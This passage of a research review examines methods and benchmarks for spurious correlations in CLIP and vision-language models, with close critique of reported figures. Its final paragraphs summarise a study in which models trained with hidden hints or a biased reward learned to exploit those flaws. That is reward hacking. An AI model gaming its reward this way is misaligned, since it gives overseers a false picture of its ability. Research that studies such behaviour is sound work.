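Some other methods do better with ResNet-50 without using group labels in training. Zhang and Ré reported 83.7% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds a year before the paper by Yang and colleagues, using an adapter trained to pull together images of the same class that CLIP places far apart. Yang and colleagues cite this work but leave it out of their comparison, saying it was designed for transfer learning and not for fine-tuning CLIP's own embedding space. The result may not be robust, since You and colleagues got only 69.9% with the same method.

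Zhu and colleagues reached 84.3% by guessing the groups. Their method has three steps:

1. It removes from each image's features the directions that correspond to the class names. If the rows of Z are the embeddings of the class texts, this means multiplying by I − Zᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹Z. A linear classifier trained on what remains has to rely more on the background.
2. Images that this classifier gets wrong probably belong to rare groups. A second classifier learns to predict both the class and whether the first classifier was wrong. During training, the method adds the logarithm of each guessed group's share of the data to that group's score. This handicaps rare groups, so the classifier must learn higher scores for them, and the handicap disappears at test time.
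3. It adds up the weights of the guessed groups in each class, which leaves an ordinary classifier with one output per class.

The first step found 80.4% of the worst-group images in the training set, but only 44.3% of the images it flagged belonged to that group. Using the true group labels instead would raise worst-group accuracy only from 84.3% to 86.8%. With the ViT, the method reached 87.2%, below the 89.7% and 90.5% of the two variants. That comparison is not quite fair, because Zhu and colleagues list the encoder as ViT-L/14, not the 336-pixel version. They also chose their models by worst-group validation accuracy, so they still needed some group labels.

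Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations*, avoided group labels in validation as well. Like the language variant, their method needs someone to name the spurious attribute. CLIP then labels each training image by that attribute, for example as a bird in a forest or a bird on water. With ResNet-50, these labels were correct for at least 68.1% of the images in every Waterbirds group. The method gives more weight to small groups and to those the model often gets wrong, and trains only a few vectors in the text prompt. Its worst-group accuracy was 81.2% with ResNet-50 and 86.5% with ViT-L/14. For ResNet-50, using the attribute's name to label the images worked better than using it in a loss on sentences.

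Research in 2026 has moved towards harder conditions. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) includes a version of Waterbirds in which every training image has the expected background, so group DRO would have no rare groups to learn from. The paper's method is almost as robust on this version as on the usual one. *Compositionality with Primitives* (2026) involves no training and changes only how CLIP uses its embeddings to classify an image. On Waterbirds, this raised the worst-group accuracy of a smaller CLIP model from 36.9% to 64.4%.

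### Did CLIP learn the link between gender and hair colour?

When they left out CelebA, Yang and colleagues also wrote that CLIP had not learned its correlation between gender and hair colour. They give no figures for this. Other researchers have measured the worst-group accuracy of untouched CLIP on the dataset, with very different results:

| Source | ResNet-50 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Chuang and colleagues | 75.9% | 72.8% |
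| Zhang and Ré | 74.0% | 62.1% |
| You and colleagues | 65.8% | 70.6% |
| Jiang and colleagues | 62.7% | 82.9% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 55.0% | 27.0% |

The wording of the prompts may explain much of why the lowest scores, from Zhu and colleagues, seem to contradict the remark. They asked CLIP to choose between "blond hair" and "non-blond hair", which share most of their words. Chuang and colleagues used "dark hair" for the second class and got 72.8% with the ViT, compared with 27.0% for Zhu and colleagues.

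It also matters which group did worst. Zhu and colleagues report an average accuracy of 85.9% with the ViT. People without blond hair make up about 85% of the dataset, split fairly evenly between men and women, so an accuracy of 27.0% on either group would have pulled the average below 71%. The worst group must be blond men or blond women. If CLIP did about equally badly on both, the cause would be the prompt rather than a link with gender, but the paper doesn't give the two scores separately.

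Other evidence suggests that CLIP has learned the link between hair color and gender. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) notes that blond men are typically the worst group on CelebA. Chuang and colleagues compared CLIP's sentence embeddings and found that the one for dark hair is more similar to sentences about men (0.83) than about women (0.78), while the one for blond hair is more similar to sentences about women (0.85) than about men (0.77). Yang and colleagues' remark may therefore be true of accuracy with their prompts, but it is too strong a claim about what CLIP has learned.

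Even if pretrained CLIP had no such shortcut, fine-tuning on CelebA could introduce one. In tests by You and colleagues, ERM lowered the ViT's worst-group accuracy from 70.6% to 23.3%, while S-CS and S-CL raised it to 86.1% and 87.8%. CelebA would therefore have been a good test of a method that works during fine-tuning, and with the ViT it would have supported the paper's argument against ERM more strongly than Waterbirds did.

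## Shortcut learning in deployed systems

Yang and colleagues open their paper by warning that spurious correlations can make a model "right for the wrong reasons", which can hide its failures until it is in use. They expect this to harm end users but give no example from a product in use. Most of the later evidence also comes from benchmarks, or from models that researchers trained to have the flaw. The evidence closest to real use is about models that anyone can download, including one for medical images.

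### Medical images

Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues (2024), in *RaVL*, cite earlier findings that models for detecting collapsed lungs in chest X-rays relied on chest tubes, and that models for detecting melanoma relied on surgical markings on the skin. A chest tube is a treatment for a collapsed lung, so a model that relies on the tube does best on patients who already have a diagnosis. *RaVL* doesn't say whether any clinic used these models.

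Varma and colleagues also examined 12 publicly available vision-language models, including PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to medicine. They tested it on recognising an enlarged heart in chest X-rays. It was 15.3 percentage points more accurate on patients with the condition when metal clips from their clothing were visible. Nobody planted this correlation for the experiment, so it is better evidence about real models than Waterbirds is.

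Their broader claim that all 12 models had learned spurious correlations is weaker. It is based on a score above zero, but the score adds up the absolute accuracy gaps for each class, so chance differences alone would make it positive.

You et al. tested the 2023 method on CheXpert, a collection of more than 200,000 chest X-rays from Stanford. The task is to detect whether an X-ray shows any illness. The 12 groups combine this label with the patient's sex and race (Black, White or other).

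| Method | ResNet-50 average | ResNet-50 worst group | ViT average | ViT worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched CLIP | 80.4% | 0.0% | 90.0% | 0.0% |
| ERM | 90.0% | 18.5% | 90.5% | 14.1% |
| Group DRO | 75.0% | 68.3% | 73.5% | 67.0% |
| S-CS (image variant) | 74.7% | 67.3% | 74.5% | 65.3% |
| S-CL (presumably the language variant) | 75.9% | 64.5% | 74.2% | 66.3% |

ERM seems to show the hidden failure that Yang and colleagues were concerned about. Both variants correct most of it, though group DRO does slightly better.

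Judging by the group sizes, ERM probably fails mostly because healthy X-rays are rare, not because it uses race or sex as a shortcut. About 90% of the X-rays show an illness, so a program that always answered "ill" would also score about 90% on average and 0% on its worst group. ERM hardly improves on that. Race and sex barely predict the label, since the share of training X-rays without illness ranges only from 9.4% for White women to 11.8% for Black men.

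The repair also has a drawback that worst-group accuracy doesn't show. If the average counts every image equally, each of the four models trained with the 2023 method must have labelled at least about 23% of the X-rays showing an illness as healthy. A hospital would probably consider a missed illness worse than a false alarm, but worst-group accuracy treats the two errors alike.

A better test would tie the label to a cue unrelated to the disease. *SpurBreast* (2025) does this for breast MRI scans. One of its datasets links the label to the scanner's magnetic field strength, another links it to the image's vertical alignment, and a third has neither link. These cues would be hard for the 2023 method to handle because it works best with familiar, nameable objects.

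### Models that answer questions about images

Many newer systems don't choose from a fixed list of classes. They take an image and a question and write an answer. In June 2025, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, published a test of spurious correlations in such models. (The first author is Yiwei Yang, not Yu Yang.) They built it from the mistakes of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model:

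1. GPT-4o answered 55,911 multiple-choice questions from existing benchmarks and got 11,225 wrong.
2. GPT-4o then picked out 1,717 errors that a spurious cue might explain. Human reviewers kept 194.
3. For each of these, an image generator made ten pictures with the cue and ten without it. The correct answer was the same for all 20.
4. The researchers kept a question if at least one of three models was 30 or more points less accurate with the cue.

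This left 124 kinds of spurious correlation. An umbrella, for example, may lead a model to answer that it's raining when the sun is visible. Each kind has one original question and ten generated pictures with the cue, for a total of 1,364 questions. The researchers tested 15 models, including these:

| Model | Original questions | Generated pictures with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
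| Llama-3.2-11B | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 37.1% | 42.9% | 78.8% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

The abstract gives 37.1% as the best score, but that is the highest only among closed models. Two open models reached 37.9%. All 15 models did worse than random guessing on the original questions.

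Those scores exaggerate the problem, because GPT-4o had answered all the original questions wrongly. Other models probably share many of its errors, whatever the cause. The generated pictures are a fairer test, and the best models get about half of those questions right. Some of the 124 correlations may still have been selected by chance. With ten pictures in each set, a 30-point gap is a difference of three pictures. A model with a true accuracy of 70% on both sets would show a gap that large about 11% of the time, and the researchers gave each question three chances to pass.

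The figures also describe models available by mid-2025. Those of late 2026 are much more capable, and they may do better here.

The SpuriVerse researchers fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B on some of the spurious correlations and tested it on others. Accuracy on the unseen correlations rose from 35.2% to 45.6% after training on original questions, and to 78.4% after training on generated pictures. The researchers conclude that a model can learn to ignore distracting cues in general.

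However, the same model became 14% worse overall. They take this to mean that models need shortcuts to perform normally. But the model could instead have learned to reject whatever answer the most prominent cue suggests, because that cue suggests a wrong answer in every generated training picture. That rule would work on unseen spurious correlations and fail on ordinary pictures, where the obvious answer is usually right. Training on a mix of misleading and helpful cues would help separate the two explanations.

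### Applying the 2023 method to such systems

The 2023 method changes a model's weights, so only people with access to them can use it. Nine of the 15 models in the SpuriVerse test are closed, and their users can mostly change only the prompt. The SpuriVerse researchers tried prompting models to describe possible spurious features first and then answer without relying on them. On the original questions, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 16.1% to 41.9%, about the level of random guessing. Two open models reached 50.0% and 51.6%. Such a prompt therefore helps, but much less than fine-tuning does.

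The method also needs a fixed set of class labels, which a model that writes free text doesn't have. Someone could restrict it to multiple-choice questions, but "sunny" might be the right answer to one question and irrelevant to the next. The SpuriVerse fine-tuning avoids this problem by training on questions and answers directly.

Someone must also be able to name the attribute. RaVL removes this requirement by working with parts of images. It cuts each image into regions and uses the model's own embeddings to group regions that look alike. One score then measures how often a group contains the region that best matches the model's wrong answer. Another compares accuracy on images with and without the feature, as the 2023 search does, but multiplies the difference by

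w = 2 · min(n₁, n₀) / (n₁ + n₀),

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of images in the class with and without the feature. If an attribute is missing from 12 of 1,200 images, w is 0.02, and a gap of 60 points counts as only 1.2. A handful of unusual images can no longer put an attribute at the top of the list, as they could in the 2023 search.

To test this, Varma and colleagues planted known correlations in fine-tuning data, such as people with couches or a red rectangle with the digit nine. They kept 654 cases in which CLIP models learned the planted link. Then they measured what share of the ten top-ranked regions contained the planted feature:

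| Ranking method | All 654 cases | 168 cases with the strongest links |
|---|---|---|
| RaVL | 61.8% | 91.1% |
| Accuracy discrepancy from the 2023 paper | 20.0% | 42.0% |
| Random order | 21.2% | 12.5% |

RaVL's reported 191% improvement over its closest competitor is thus an improvement over random order. The comparison is also a little unfair to the 2023 search, which relies on named objects and a person's judgement, because Varma and colleagues gave all the methods the same unnamed regions and tested only the ranking. Still, the result suggests accuracy gaps alone are a poor guide unless the model depends heavily on the cue.

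RaVL then fine-tunes the model with a loss that pushes the suspicious regions away from the class names. In the 106 cases with everyday photographs where its search had worked best, mean worst-group accuracy was 40.8%, compared with 31.0% for ordinary fine-tuning, 30.7% for the 2023 method, and 37.7% for repeating selected training images. The "8.2%" improvement the paper reports is relative to the 37.7% and equals 3.1 percentage points.

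The 2023 method did much worse here than on Waterbirds, where it clearly beat ERM. The set-up may be part of the reason. Varma and colleagues froze the text encoder when they created the flawed models. If they also froze it during the repair, the 2023 loss terms that compare sentences could have had no effect.

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *StarFT*, also describe attributes in words, but get them from a language model. They prompted it for possible spurious correlations in photographs, and it produced general concepts such as background, texture and resolution. It then generated specific phrases, such as "in the mountains", which the researchers added to the class captions.

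For each image, the original CLIP model assigns probabilities to these extended captions for all the wrong classes. StarFT adds a penalty when the fine-tuned model's probabilities q depart from the original ones q̃:

L = (1/N) Σᵢ KL(q̃ᵢ ‖ qᵢ).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same, so the penalty discourages fine-tuning from strengthening the link between an image and a background phrase. It is meant to prevent new shortcuts and does not directly remove existing ones.

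Kim and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on Waterbirds without any Waterbirds training. Worst-group accuracy rose from 25.9% to 40.2%, and average accuracy from 87.1% to 90.1%. Fine-tuning with CLIP's contrastive loss alone lowered worst-group accuracy to 21.5%. The improvement is surprising for a penalty that ties the model to its original behaviour, but the model still misclassifies about six in ten images in the worst group. Waterbirds is also a favourable test, because a list of common backgrounds covers the shortcut it tests. A general list for photographs wouldn't include shortcuts such as the field strength of an MRI scanner.

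### Many correlations at once

Yang and colleagues left open whether their method would work on several spurious correlations at once, and a real system is likely to have many. In 2023, Siddharth Joshi, Yu Yang, Mirzasoleiman and others introduced two harder datasets and trained more than 5,000 models to compare eight existing methods. All eight performed poorly when there were more classes or groups. Methods that infer the groups also performed poorly when the network learned the spurious feature late in training, because they use the network's early mistakes to find the rare images.

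*Invariant Learning via Probability of Sufficient and Necessary Causes* (2023) reports results on one of these datasets, SpuCoAnimals, which has four classes (landbirds, waterbirds, small dogs and big dogs) and eight groups with different backgrounds. ERM had an average accuracy of 80.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 8.3%. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy to 36.7% but lowered average accuracy to 50.7%. Random guessing among four classes would score 25%, so even training with full group labels didn't produce a useful classifier. The comparison didn't include the CLIP method, but that method closely matched group DRO in other tests, so there is little reason to expect it to do much better here.

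One response is to train against many possible correlations without deciding which ones matter. *Spuriousness-Aware Meta-Learning for Learning Robust Classifiers* (2024) uses vision-language models to detect many attributes, then simulates different sets of spurious correlations during training. According to the paper, biases in the vision-language models can carry over into the detected attributes. StarFT can also combine its three concepts. Compared with using background alone, this lowered ImageNet accuracy from 82.9% to 82.4% and raised average accuracy on four altered versions of ImageNet from 64.4% to 64.8%. Both changes are small, and three broad concepts are far fewer than the 124 correlations in SpuriVerse.

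Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best methods on one benchmark can do poorly on another. They advise practitioners to choose a method using the benchmark most similar to their own problem. A hospital worried about differences between scanners should therefore give more weight to a test like SpurBreast than to Waterbirds, or even than to CheXpert with groups based on race and sex.

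### Shortcuts in reasoning models

Mirzasoleiman has since studied a related problem in language models that write out their reasoning. In *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026), Xue, Zhang and colleagues, including Mirzasoleiman, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to solve polynomial equations using reinforcement learning that rewarded only a correct final answer. They varied the token budget, which limits how much text the model can write, and tested the model on mixed arithmetic, which wasn't in the training data.

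Accuracy on polynomials peaked at a training budget of 256 tokens and then fell slightly, while accuracy on arithmetic kept improving up to the largest budget, 4,096. This held even when every model could use 4,096 tokens in the test, so the difference came from training. With small budgets, the reward stayed near zero for a long time and began to rise only when the answers suddenly became shorter. The models trained with these budgets had learned to answer with little intermediate reasoning, which worked on polynomials but transferred less well.

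Xue and colleagues explain this by dividing a model's prediction into a general procedure, which improves with the number of reasoning steps k, and a shortcut that works only on familiar problems. Under their assumptions,

error on familiar problems ≤ δₖ,

C₁εₖ ≤ error on new problems ≤ C₂(εₖ + ρₖ).

Here δₖ is the lowest penalised error the shortcut can achieve alone, and εₖ is the lowest error of the general procedure alone. The training penalty on that procedure is at most ρₖ, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. If the shortcut fits the familiar problems well, δₖ is small from the start, and we can learn nothing about εₖ from good results on those problems.

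In their numerical example, the general procedure must multiply a number by 2 but can multiply it by at most 1.1 in each step. After one step, the error on new problems is at least (2 − 1.1)², or 0.81. Eight steps are enough, since 1.1⁸ is about 2.14. The error on new problems is then at most 0.056. The error on familiar problems stays below 0.006 throughout.

The practical advice is to train with longer reasoning than the validation score seems to require. The language-model evidence comes from one small model and one pair of topics, though the same pattern appeared in a synthetic task with a different kind of network. The researchers note that longer reasoning may not help with shortcuts that the training penalty doesn't discourage. Unlike the CLIP method, this approach doesn't require anyone to identify the shortcut.

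Xue and colleagues present their work as a study of generalisation. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) connects more directly to AI safety because it treats shortcut reasoning as a result of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the training set-up instead of doing the task. Its researchers trained models with hidden hints or a biased reward until they earned more reward than models trained without these flaws. The models trained with the flaws learned to exploit them and lost reasoning ability.

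The 2023 paper discusses harm to users and unfair representation but not reward hacking, so any link between reward hacking and its CLIP experiments is an analogy. In both cases a model gets a good score in an unintended way, but the remedy carries over only in part. Separating attributes from classes might help with a hint in a question, because the hint is a feature of the input that someone could describe, like the water behind a bird. It wouldn't correct a biased reward, which is a fault in the grading.
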